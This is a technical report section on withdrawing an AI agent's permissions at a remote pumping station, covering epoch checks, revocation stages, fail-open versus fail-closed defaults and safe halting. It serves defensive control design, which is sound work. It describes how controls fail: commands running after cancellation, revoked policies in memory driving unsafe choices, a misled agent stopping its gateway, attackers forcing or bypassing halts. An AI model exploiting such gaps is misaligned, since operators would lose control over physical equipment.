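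An envelope may also contain the address of a service that reports revocations. If it does, the verifier has to reject the envelope whenever it can't reach that service, except under a documented policy for low-risk actions. The operator should leave the address out of the station's authorisations, because otherwise the agent could open the valve only during contacts.

The draft has no field to cap the total number of calls. An issuer can get the same effect with the draft's rate limit, for example by allowing 50 actions per 12 hours in an envelope that lasts 12 hours, provided the verifier starts the 12-hour window when the envelope becomes valid. A verifier that can't keep the count must reject any envelope whose issuer marked the rate limit as required.

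The station's operator doesn't have to wait for any of this to settle, because it controls the server, the issuing program and the enforcement point. It can use a simple format of its own and replace it in a later software update. It needs a shared format once another company's equipment has to check the authorisations, for instance if the valve's manufacturer builds the enforcement point into the valve.

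## Withdrawing capabilities and stopping work already begun

At 06:00 the operator authorises the pumping station's agent for 13 hours, and at 07:00 decides to replace it. The order can't reach the station before the noon contact. Even then, a command the agent sent at 11:59 may still be waiting in a queue. The station has to end the agent's permission and also prevent anything begun under it from moving the valve afterwards.

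### Three ways for a capability to end

| Trigger | What the station needs | Works offline | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time runs out | Its own timer | Yes | The agent keeps the capability after finishing the work |
| The subtask ends | A sensor reading or test result that marks the end | Yes | Somebody has to define an end that the station can detect |
| A revocation order arrives | A message from the operator | No | An outage or a jammed link delays it |

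Retries and extra servers can't guarantee that a revocation order will arrive. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, note that no protocol can force an unreachable gateway to learn that a permission has been withdrawn. An offline station can act only on its own timer and sensors. The operator should therefore choose the length of the authorisation as if no order will ever arrive, and use orders to end it sooner when the link works.

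### Ending a capability with its subtask

Portico is a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws each temporary permission when the work that justified it is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, explains it with a task in which the agent adds a timeout setting to one file of a program and carries it through to a second file, `src/serialization.py`:

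| Step | What the agent does | What Portico does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Gives access to the first file, its test and the test command |
| 2 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the task never needs them |
| 3 | Asks for access to `src/serialization.py` | Grants it and issues new handles |
| 4 | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the handles |
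| 6 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses |

A handle is an opaque reference to one file and one kind of access. The agent may still remember the file's name after step 5, but it cannot open the file with the name alone.

The agent can't decide when a subtask is over. Portico determines this from the result of a test it launched, a change of phase in the surrounding workflow, or a decision from an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, Portico logs the statement and takes no action. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new event from one of these trusted sources, not just a request from the model.

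Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its grant had ended, Portico refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them all. In six scripted cases that tried to write through an old handle, Portico allowed none of the forbidden writes and the other version allowed all six. Six further cases with a live model, covering files, version control and network requests, had the same results.

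These samples are small, and the results follow almost directly from the design. They show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission. All the tests used coding agents, and none ran on edge hardware.

Withdrawing capabilities early can also prevent agents from finishing their tasks. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents under Portico finished 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while agents that kept their grants finished all 42. Agents under Portico fell short because some grants ended too soon, some tasks had no way to reopen a grant, and some models never requested it.

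At the pumping station, a subtask might be to bring the pressure below 5 bar. The enforcement point reads the sensor itself and ends the capability once the pressure has stayed below 5 bar for a minute. If that takes three minutes, the agent loses the remaining seven minutes of its ten-minute capability. If the pressure later rises above the limit, the new reading can justify a new grant. A broken sensor might never register the drop in pressure, so the capability still needs its expiry time.

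### What still happens after a stop

Withdrawing a permission does not stop a command that has already passed the check. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this gap and says that if a grant ends while an approved call is on its way, the system must check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured how often ordinary agent software leaves this gap open. It tested six frameworks, which are libraries for building agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each test ran a small program without a language model, cancelled it while a tool was working, and checked a log to see whether the tool's action still happened.

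In all six frameworks, an action could happen after the caller was told the run had been cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread. Three of these stopped cleanly when the tool used Python's mechanism for interruptible tasks. The sixth, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, had no case in which it stopped cleanly, because JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of operation once it has started.

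Timeout handling varied more. OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least warns the developer. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action still took place.

Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, behaved much the same way. A job that never checked in with the server still carried out its action after being cancelled, while one that checked in regularly received the cancellation and stopped. At the station, a valve movement that takes several commands should likewise include a check for cancellation before each one.

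Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every action must pass through. Each action carries the identity of its run, and once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all actions from it, however late they arrive. If its disk log is on, SoundGate saves the cancellation before acknowledging it. When Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a run and restarted it, it still refused the cancelled run's actions. In 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

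The station's enforcement point can keep the same kind of list. It has to save each cancellation before confirming it, or a cancelled run could resume after a power cut.

SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. If the agent at the station opened the valve to 50 percent a minute before its capability was revoked, the valve stays at 50 percent until somebody or something closes it. An operator who withdraws an agent should therefore also specify the valve's position.

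### An epoch number at the valve

A list of cancelled runs at the enforcement point doesn't help if the enforcement point itself stalls between checking a command and sending it. An operating system can suspend a program for minutes when memory runs short. Suppose that happens at the station:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09:58 | The enforcement point approves an opening to 50 percent, two seconds before the capability expires |
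| 10:09:59 | The operating system suspends the enforcement point before it sends the command |
| 10:10:00 | The capability expires, and the issuing program doesn't renew it |
| 10:14:00 | The enforcement point resumes and sends the command |

The program has no faults, but because it resumes at a line after the check, it opens the valve four minutes after the agent lost the right to do so.

An epoch number prevents this. It works like the counter that reveals a change to the control switch, except that the issuing program raises it whenever it ends an agent's authority. Every capability contains the epoch in which the program issued it, and the enforcement point copies that number into each command for the valve's controller to compare:

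```
on a new epoch n from the issuing program:
    if n > current: save n as current, then confirm
on a command from the enforcement point:
    if command.epoch != current: refuse
    otherwise check the switch and move the valve
```

In the example, the issuing program raises the epoch from 7 to 8 when the capability expires. The command that arrives at 10:14 carries epoch 7, so the controller refuses it. The same comparison stops a command delayed in a queue. It doesn't depend on the time, so it suits a simple device without a clock.

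When a new agent takes over, the issuing program should wait for the controller to confirm the new epoch before issuing any capability under it. If the controller received the new epoch number, 8, only with the new agent's first command, it could still accept an old command that arrived earlier. The controller also has to keep the epoch number through a power cut.

If the whole computer freezes, the issuing program can't raise the epoch either. The controller should therefore run its own timer. If a minute passes without a message from the issuing program, the controller should drop the current epoch and then accept only a higher one.

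A diagram in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows the equivalent case in software development. A worker has lost its authority but hasn't been told, and it tries to change a shared project. Only the epoch check at the project stops it. Jarmak adds that a current epoch only entitles a worker to have its change evaluated, so the change may still be rejected.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested which part of a stop does the work. A separate process first confirmed that it had scheduled an action. The test program then intervened in one of three ways, and the process tried to carry out the action anyway:

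| Intervention | Can the agent get new permissions? | The action already scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the process acknowledged | Yes | Went through, in both cases |
| The issuer also stopped granting permissions | No | Went through, in the one case |
| The place where the action happens also refused the old epoch | No | Refused, in both cases |

The refusal also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the stop. The test covered only 17 cases, and the actions were harmless records on one computer. But in every row the process had scheduled its action before the intervention, so the difference must come from the check at the point of action. For the station, that point is the valve's controller.

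### Authority that an agent has passed on

An agent may have delegated its authority before losing it. Suppose the operator authorises a valve agent and a maintenance agent, and each lets the same diagnostic agent read the pressure. If the operator withdraws the valve agent's delegation to the diagnostic agent, the diagnostic agent should still be able to read the pressure, because the maintenance agent's delegation remains valid.

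Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. They draw the delegations as arrows in a graph *G*, starting from the authorities that everybody trusts. Withdrawing an arrow *e* should cut off these agents:

T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path of arrows leading to them from a trusted authority. Withdrawing an arrow removes an agent's authority only if every such path to that agent used the arrow.

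Simpler methods can stop too many agents or too few. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would also stop the diagnostic agent. Revoking only the agents in the operator's own records would miss one that the valve's manufacturer runs, even if its authority came entirely through the withdrawn delegation. Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid source of authority. Their rule kept the agent working in all 320, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would have stopped it.

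A program must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the operator withdraws both delegations to the diagnostic agent. If the program calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it counts the other delegation as still supporting the agent, so combining the two results would revoke nothing.

The rule assumes that one valid source is enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs two approvals. It is also unsuitable when the diagnostic agent itself has been compromised, because the operator then wants to stop the agent even if a valid source still vouches for it.

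Work in progress needs separate treatment. If the diagnostic agent started a job under the valve agent's authority and that authority is withdrawn, the job shouldn't automatically continue under the maintenance agent's delegation. Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch, in which the system decides again whether the remaining delegation permits exactly that job and records the change. The pumping station avoids this problem because it has a single agent and a delegation depth of zero.

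### Old rules in the agent's memory

Many agents store facts between tasks in a memory system, a database they search for facts relevant to the current question. When a fact changes, some of these systems mark the old version as invalid but keep it as a record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark has any effect.

In one study, researchers loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. They gave the search results to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study used nine models and nine scenarios, including one in which the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one didn't.

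Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Graphiti did this with its default settings, and mem0 did it only after the researchers switched off a filter that is normally on. With these results in front of them, the models chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials:

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
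| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked facts from the search results | 0% |

The instruction achieved little because the models received only the text of the two policies, with no mark showing which was out of date. The filter depends on such a mark, which is often unavailable. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary prose, three systems (mem0, langmem and cognee) stored both policies without recording that one had replaced the other. Zep, the fifth system, recorded some of the changes but didn't pass the mark to the application.

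Guessing which fact is older can make an agent less safe. An early version of the researchers' filter guessed from the order of the search results. On a system that returned no dates, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the share of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 percent.

At the station, an agent that remembers bundle 41 still can't open the valve fully, but it may waste attempts on openings that bundle 42 forbids, or report to the operator that full opening is available. The station could label each remembered rule with its bundle's sequence number and exclude rules from earlier bundles whenever the agent searches its memory.

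### When a revocation is complete

Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. Applied to the station, they look like this:

| Stage | At the station | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The operator's server records the withdrawal | The order hasn't left the server |
| C1 | The server queues a signed order | The link is down |
| C2 | The station acknowledges the order | The station may lose it in a power cut |
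| C3 | The station verifies the order and saves it | The valve's controller still accepts the old epoch |
| C4 | The enforcement point and the controller confirm that they refuse the agent | A command accepted earlier may still be running |
| C5 | Observation shows no movement by the withdrawn agent during a set period | Something outside the observed equipment or period |

Their main experiment measured what happens when revocation fails between C3 and C4. Eight gateways controlled access to files and a database, and two receivers each passed revocation orders to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved every order, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have worked. The receiver's four gateways kept accepting calls, and in each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls took effect. A second run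 on newly installed machines gave identical figures. With the connection working, none of the calls took effect.

The proportion was about half because the test was designed to cut off half the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such a fault occurs in practice. In a further test, a live agent made 344 more calls after a revocation that had stopped at C3, and 145 of them changed something. When the revocation reached C4, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls.

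The researchers also applied three definitions of "complete" to eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. Treating a saved order as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Requiring a confirmation from every gateway still gave five wrong answers, because some actions had gone through anyway or nobody had finished checking. Requiring all the evidence up to C5 gave no wrong answers.

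Before the station reports a revocation as complete, it should therefore confirm that:

- it has verified the order and saved it where a restart can't erase it;
- the issuing program has stopped granting and renewing capabilities for the agent, and for any agent that depended on it alone;
- the enforcement point refuses the agent, and the valve's controller has saved the new epoch;
- every command sent under the old epoch has a known outcome, including any that was on the wire when the epoch changed;
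- the valve's position sensor shows no movement under the old epoch for, say, ten minutes afterwards.

Matching each command to its outcome by a unique number is safer than checking that the queues are empty. As Zhu and Wang point out, both queues can be empty while a message is travelling between them. If the controller accepted a command just before the epoch changed, the station should still report the valve's movement and final position.

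The report needs three answers, which Zhu and Wang also use: complete, not complete, and unknown. A missing confirmation means "unknown", however long the operator has waited. If the noon contact lasts only a minute, the station can confirm at noon that the valve rejects the old agent, but it can't report the ten minutes of observation until 18:00.

If the noon contact fails, the operator's server can only record the revocation's status as unknown. Even after the 13-hour authorisation ends, it can't report the revocation as complete, because a command from before the deadline may have left the valve open, and only the station's next report will show the valve's position.

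## Deciding whether to halt when integrity cannot be confirmed

When the noon contact fails, the operator's server can record "unknown" and wait until 18:00. The station has less time, because at 12:01 its agent may request to open the valve. If the station can't confirm that its policy is intact and current, it has to either refuse the request or allow it on incomplete evidence.

### What the default covers

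Under the fail-closed default, the enforcement point allows an action only if it can confirm four things at that moment: the bundle in force passes its signature and hash checks, the bundle has not expired, the station has no record of its revocation, and the operator's last signed reply is recent enough for that kind of action. The enforcement point denies the action if any check fails or the station can't complete it.

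After an action is denied, the station's computer keeps running, looks for updates and reports the fault. A valve that is already open stays open until something closes it, so the operator has to plan separately how the equipment will shut down.

A single "policy failure" alarm would cover at least five conditions that need different responses. (A newly downloaded bundle that fails its checks is not among them, because the station simply keeps using its last verified bundle.)

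| Condition | Likely harmless cause | Attack that looks the same | Valve openings | Sensor readings and reports | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The installed bundle fails its signature or hash check | A worn storage card | Somebody edited the rules | Deny at once | Built-in minimum only | A clean copy that passes every check |
| No valid bundle exists | A new board, or a key revoked before the replacement bundle arrived | Somebody deleted the bundle | Deny | Built-in minimum only | The first verified bundle |
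| The bundle has expired | The publisher forgot to sign a new one | A freeze attack | Deny | Built-in minimum only | A newer bundle |
| Freshness is unknown | A storm has cut the link | A jammed link | Allow until the 13-hour authorisation ends, then deny | Allow until the bundle expires | A signed reply from the operator |
| The enforcement program is down | A crash | Somebody stopped the program | None get through, because the valve's controller accepts commands from no other program | Only a fault report from the update program | A restart and a full verification |

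The built-in minimum is a short list of actions in the station's own software, such as reading the sensors and sending a fault report. It doesn't depend on a bundle, so the operator can still see what is happening at a station that has lost its policy.

Mindburn further divides stale policy into six kinds and proposes a separate reason code for each, because each requires a different response from the operator. One easily missed kind occurs when a tool changes and the policy no longer describes it. Suppose a technician fits a new valve whose controller interprets "60" as 60 percent closed. Bundle 42 is still signed and current, but its limit is now wrong. Mindburn proposes putting a hash of the tool's interface description in the policy so that the enforcement point can detect a mismatch.

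### The argument for halting

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which the user notices and reports, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets someone in, and nobody may notice for a long time.

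"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" discusses how to design access rules, not how to handle worn storage cards or lost radio links. But its argument for denying access by default carries over fairly well, because someone will complain if a station wrongly refuses to open its valve, while a station running edited rules may look normal.

A halt costs something too, so the operator has to compare costs. Suppose a halt costs 500, mostly for a technician's trip, and tampering costs 200,000 because it bursts the old pipe. If *p* is the probability that a failed check is due to tampering, carrying on costs 200,000 × *p* on average. Halting costs 500 whatever the cause. Halting is therefore cheaper when:

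p > 500 / 200,000 = 0.25%

Here *p* is the share of failed checks that come from tampering, not the share of stations that somebody attacks. It can differ greatly from one condition to another, as these invented rates show:

| What the station detects | Harmless cases per station | Tampering per station | Share due to tampering | Average cost of carrying on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
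| Installed bundle fails its hash check | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.99% | 1,980 | Halt |
| One missed contact | 20 a year | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.005% | 10 | Carry on |
| No contact for 13 hours | 1 in 4 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.40% | 797 | Halt |

In this example, jamming is ten times as common as editing the bundle, but a single missed contact does not justify halting because storms cause so many missed contacts.

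The threshold also depends on how much halting costs and how much loss it prevents. If a closed valve would cause 50,000 worth of flooding, halting is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 25 percent. If an intruder could do half the damage anyway by turning the valve by hand, halting prevents only half the loss, and the original threshold doubles to 0.5 percent.

The calculation assumes a fixed rate of tampering, but attackers adapt to the rule. If the station allows actions whenever a check fails, an attacker can remove the agent's limits without forging a signature, by filling the storage card, crashing the enforcement program or cutting the link. The share of failures due to tampering would rise once attackers learned of this, so an operator can't safely choose the rule from past failure rates alone.

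*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that holds the credentials for changing cloud infrastructure and uses them only for requests with a valid certificate. The broker fails closed: if it can't reach the service that announces revocations, it assumes that the certificate is no longer valid. He and Yu explain that otherwise an attacker could isolate the broker and keep using an old certificate.

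In their tests, the broker relied on its last revocation data for five seconds after a simulated loss of connection, then rejected every request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports a similar result for a program that authorises agents' actions. The program denied or deferred all 200 requests during timeouts or after someone used its kill switch. These results show that failing closed is practical to build, but not whether it is worth the lost work, which neither test measured. Both programs also ran on well-connected computers.

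The argument is stronger in some ways for edge agents. A stranger can reach the pump house and make a check fail on purpose. Nobody would see a warning on the station's screen. An agent allowed to open the valve once every ten minutes could do so 36 times before the next contact. And the operator can't recover released water the way they could restore a deleted file from a backup.

But the same remoteness makes halts harder to recover from. Worn storage cards and links that fail in bad weather can cause false alarms, and each one may require a long drive.

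### The argument for staying available

Most failed checks are probably harmless, and sometimes hundreds of thousands of harmless failures occur at once. In October 2026 an error in its documentation led the certificate company GoDaddy to revoke 403,643 of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, according to the Russian news report *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026). Browsers warned visitors away from the affected sites, including government ones, although there was no attacker. In a status message that appears in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), the software company Etail Solutions told its customers that the revocation was purely a compliance matter and that nobody had compromised its certificate.

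Failing closed also stops the agent whenever the enforcement program is down. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, both are working 99.8 percent of the time, and the agent's annual downtime rises from about 9 hours to 17.5. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post about safety filters for language models, describes outages in which the main model was working but every request failed because the filter in front of it had timed out.

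An attacker can also cause a halt. tianpan.co cites research in which about 30 characters, planted in a shared prompt template, made the safety model Llama Guard 3 reject over 97 percent of requests containing them. This kind of attack could work on a model that screens the station's outgoing reports, though not on the station's fixed rules.

Against the station itself, a radio jammer is enough. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* has an especially strict rule for lost connections:

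time since last attestation > epoch length ⇒ deny every action

An attestation proves to a remote authority that the device is running the approved software and policy, and an epoch is the period for which that proof is valid. In the paper's healthcare example, an epoch lasts 60 seconds. The pumping station connects briefly four times a day, so under the same rule its agent could act for about four minutes a day.

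The paper acknowledges the jamming weakness mentioned earlier and adds that an attacker could get the same result by corrupting the address records that devices use to find the authority. It names medical monitoring and energy grids as settings where this matters, but accepts the loss of service so that devices never act on an outdated policy. It nevertheless rates the remaining risk from a long disconnection as "low" in its threat table, while acknowledging in its list of limitations that backup routes to the authority don't eliminate the problem.

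The paper's formal verification doesn't settle whether a device should halt when it can't confirm integrity. A program checked 324 distinct states of a simplified model and found none in which a forbidden action got through, but a system that refused every action would also pass that test. The other main property requires policy updates to arrive eventually, and no property requires permitted actions to go ahead eventually.

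Halting too readily may also lead operators to disable the integrity check. An engineer who has driven out three times to replace a worn storage card may turn the check off before the fourth trip, leaving the station with no protection against tampering. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. It is hard to say how often operators disable such checks, but a looser check that stays on protects the station better than a strict one that someone has turned off.

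Halting can also be dangerous. If the valve has to open to relieve rising water, a station that blocks every opening could cause a flood.

These objections are stronger against some halts than others. A jammer must keep a transmitter near the site throughout the attack, and the operator sees the missed contacts. Allowing unlimited actions during an outage would stop the jammer from halting the station, but would also let the jammer bypass the policy. The station can avoid both problems by continuing for a limited time under rules it has already verified. A hash mismatch is different because the station can no longer confirm whose rules it would be following.

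### Why Cisco's DefenseClaw fails open

DefenseClaw is Cisco's control layer for AI coding agents. Before each tool call, a small script called a hook asks a separate gateway program for a decision. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes two ways in which this can fail, and by default the hook allows the call in both:

| Failure | Default | Setting that blocks the call |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is unreachable or reports a server error | Allow, with a warning | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY=1` |
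| The gateway rejects the query as invalid, or its answer is malformed or contains no decision | Allow, with a warning and a log entry | `hook_fail_mode` set to `closed` |

Cisco lets the agent keep running when the gateway is unreachable because it expects developers to suffer more from losing their tool at every gateway restart than from a short lapse in observability. That is sensible on a laptop, where the developer sees the warning and can stop the agent. But a developer who relies on DefenseClaw to block dangerous commands loses more than observability. A misled agent with a command-line tool might even stop the gateway, depending on its permissions.

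That reason doesn't apply to malformed answers. Cisco considers them a likely sign of misconfiguration and says the operator should be prominently alerted. It notes that blocking the call makes malformed answers impossible to ignore, but still recommends allowing it.

Cisco advises blocking calls on both bad answers and an unreachable gateway only for regulated services with several customers, where no inspection may be missed. For what it calls strict production with a single customer, it recommends blocking on bad answers but allowing calls when the gateway is unreachable, so an attacker who can stop the gateway gets every call through.

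The defaults seem stable. Cisco's *Breaking changes* limits such changes to major versions and lists none to the failure settings for version 7.0. An operator still has other things to check. Cisco leaves the guardrail disabled after installation until somebody sets it up. A separate plugin, documented in ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security*, only logs threats by default, though it checks the gateway every 60 seconds and warns when protection is down. Cisco's *Capability Matrix* lists which coding agents support failing closed, and Cisco shows no such support for Windsurf.

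The configuration file also has an old setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, which defaults to `closed`, but the hooks ignore it. An operator who sees it could easily believe that the agent stops when the gateway does. The only reliable way to check is to stop the gateway and see whether a tool call goes through.

Cisco chose differently for Hypershield, which enforces security rules on network traffic. According to its release notes (Cisco, 2026), a switch cut off from its control system keeps enforcing the last policy it installed. A power cycle erases that policy from the switch's memory, so the switch blocks traffic until it reconnects and receives the policy again. Cisco recommends a second switch to cover that period. The pumping station has no second computer and may wait six hours for a connection, so it depends on the copy of the bundle on its disk.

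### Outages caused by expiry

An expiry date can stop a healthy system even when there is no attacker. In May 2019 a certificate behind the signatures on Firefox add-ons expired, and browsers around the world disabled working add-ons. Mozilla released a corrected version within two days. The signature check was meant to protect users, but the failure also disabled NoScript in Tor Browser, leaving people who used that script blocker for protection less safe.

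In March 2025 a ten-year-old certificate expired in Google's second-generation Chromecast, a device for playing video on a television. Phones then would not connect to it. Google took several days to repair the devices, and owners who tried a factory reset in the meantime made the repair harder.

Logitech had a similar failure in January 2026, when an expired certificate stopped its two Mac programs for configuring mice and keyboards, Options+ and G HUB, from working. TechSpot dates the failure to 5 January, while PC Gamer gives the expiry date as 6 January. Logitech had last renewed the certificate five years earlier, according to PC Gamer. Logitech (2026) had a patch by 7 January, but the expired certificate had also disabled the programs' updater, so every user had to install the patch by hand. The installer that companies use for mass deployment failed too, according to Logitech, and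 some users lost their settings by reinstalling before the patch came out. Logitech (2026) marked the incident resolved on 11 January.

Microsoft may have made the same mistake. On 31 August 2026, Exchange Online customers couldn't reach their email, and some couldn't open the administration page either. *EX1464935* (2026), a post published that evening on the blog Born's Tech and Windows World, quotes an error message about an expired certificate. Microsoft had confirmed the outage by then, but not the cause.

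These cases show that a halt can cost far more than 500. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from a report by DigiCert, which sells certificates and certificate-management software and so has an interest in a high number. If a halt did cost 250,000, halting to prevent a loss of 200,000 would never be worthwhile. The cases don't show that failing closed is wrong on balance. Outages make the news, while attacks prevented by a certificate check usually don't, so nobody can estimate the share of harmless failures from a list of outages.

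The first practical measure the operator of the pumping station can take is to keep the repair channel independent of whatever expires. The station's update program must be able to fetch and verify bundle 43 after bundle 42 has expired, with a key that is still valid. Microsoft faces this problem on a large scale in 2027, when certificates that let Windows computers recognise the genuine update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June, according to its *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Most computers will receive new certificates through the ordinary monthly updates, but administrators of some Windows versions must act beforehand.

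Short lifetimes may help, because a team that signs a bundle every week is less likely to forget than one that renews a certificate every five years. But Joomla's updater failed after a missed signing even though its metadata was short-lived, so the publisher still needs an alarm well before each bundle expires.

Devices that share a bundle also stop together when it expires. If 100 stations share bundle 42 and nobody signs a replacement, all 100 stop at the same minute, at a cost of 50,000. A station has only its own expired bundle to check, which isn't enough to distinguish a missed signing from a freeze attack. The operator can distinguish them, because an attacker would have to block 100 links at once. The operator could also spread the bundles' expiry dates over several days, so that the first station to stop gives warning before the others expire.

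### Where to halt, and who decides

The argument for halting is strongest when the installed bundle fails its check, no valid bundle exists, or the enforcement program is down, because the station would otherwise be following unknown rules or none. For actions that can't be undone, the station should stop at once. A better storage card or a spare computer is a sounder answer to false alarms than a weaker check.

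Unknown freshness calls for graded restriction. The station still has genuine rules and doubts only whether they are the latest, so it can reduce what the agent may do as that doubt grows:

| Time since the last signed reply | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 13 hours | Everything that bundle 42 allows |
| 13 to 25 hours | Read sensors, send reports and open the valve up to 30 percent |
| More than 25 hours | Read sensors and send reports |

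The middle row requires a second authorisation, which the operator's server issues with the first and which covers only small openings. The 30 percent limit has to be safe even for an agent that the operator has just withdrawn, because the station may not have received notice of the withdrawal. If no opening is that safe, the middle row should be removed.

Expiry is harder to classify. The rules are genuine, as they are when freshness is unknown, but the publisher has signed a statement that they should no longer apply, and the station should respect that. A publisher who wants some functions to continue after expiry can sign a rule for that too, for example by allowing sensor readings for another month.

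Halting the agent or reducing its limit is not enough when refusing to act is dangerous. If a valve may have to open during a flood, a simple mechanical float or a separate controller should open it, independently of the agent and its policy. The operator can then let the agent fail closed without risking that the valve stays shut during a flood.

Often nobody deliberately decides whether a device should halt when its integrity can't be confirmed. According to tianpan.co, whether a system fails open or closed usually depends on how a programmer happened to handle an error. A handler that logs the error and continues fails open, and one that turns every error into a refusal fails closed. Relying on a product's default isn't much better, since the vendor doesn't know what the device will control.

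The operator should decide with the engineer who knows the pipe, before the station goes into service, whether to halt when integrity cannot be confirmed. A burst pipe would also harm people who live downstream, so the operator should count their losses as well as its own. The agent should have no say, because an attacker could mislead it into arguing against a halt.

The rule for what to do when the bundle fails its check belongs in the station's own software, or in a settings file with the same protection as the trust store. It would be useless inside the bundle, because the station can no longer trust the bundle at that point. The limits for unknown freshness can stay in the bundle, because the bundle still passes its checks when only its freshness is unknown.

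Even a careful decision made in advance will sometimes turn out to be wrong. He and Yu therefore provide an emergency override. A person signs it with a separate key that agents cannot access, and the broker checks it against an emergency policy, raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. At the pumping station, a technician on site could use the override to open the valve while the link is down. It should cover a single opening and expire within an hour, or the station may still be relying on it months after the emergency.

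## Halting safely, recovering and rehearsing the failure

Halting the agent leaves the valve where the last command put it. AutonomyOps' *Security Model* describes an agent runtime that denies every tool call when the policy bundle is missing or corrupt. At the pumping station, the agent could then neither open nor close the valve, even if doing so would help. The operator therefore has to choose a safe state for the valve in advance and assign something other than the agent to put it in that state.

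### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from the manual of a company that makes robot arms, defines them as in the middle column:

| Category | How the machine stops | What this means for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | The motor stops partway, unless a spring moves the valve |
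| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The valve reaches a chosen position, then the motor loses power |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The valve holds its position, and the motor can start again |

Denying the agent new actions doesn't cut power to the valve. The valve stays powered, much as it would after a category 2 stop, and ready for the next command from anyone the controller accepts. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, says that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. A technician who reaches into the valve therefore needs a switch that disconnects the motor, even if the policy software reports that it has halted the agent.

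Cutting the power has its own risks. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm can leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its control system has a fault. Similarly, if the station's valve controller is faulty, cutting the motor's power may be the only option. If the policy is in doubt but the controller still works, the controller should bring the valve to rest. Schneider Electric bases the choice of category on the risk assessment and the machine's function.

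Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Whether a vehicle can safely stop at once depends on where it is. A delivery robot on a wide, empty pavement can do so with little risk. A car on a railway crossing is in far more danger if it stops at once than if it first drives another 20 metres, so it needs enough working software to get off the tracks.

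### Halting the valve

Suppose the station's hourly check finds that somebody has changed 60 to 100 in the installed bundle's data file. At that moment, the valve is opening from 20 to 50 percent.

| Step | What the station does | What the operator has to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse | The enforcement point denies the agent's requests, and the issuing program raises the epoch | A command may already be in a queue; the controller refuses it because it carries the old epoch |
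| 2. Settle the stroke | The controller lets a closing stroke finish but interrupts an opening one | Closing too fast can damage the pipe |
| 3. Hand over | A simple level controller takes charge of the valve | The agent must not send commands at the same time |
| 4. Raise the alarm | The station reports the reason to the operator and switches on a lamp outside | The next contact may be six hours away |
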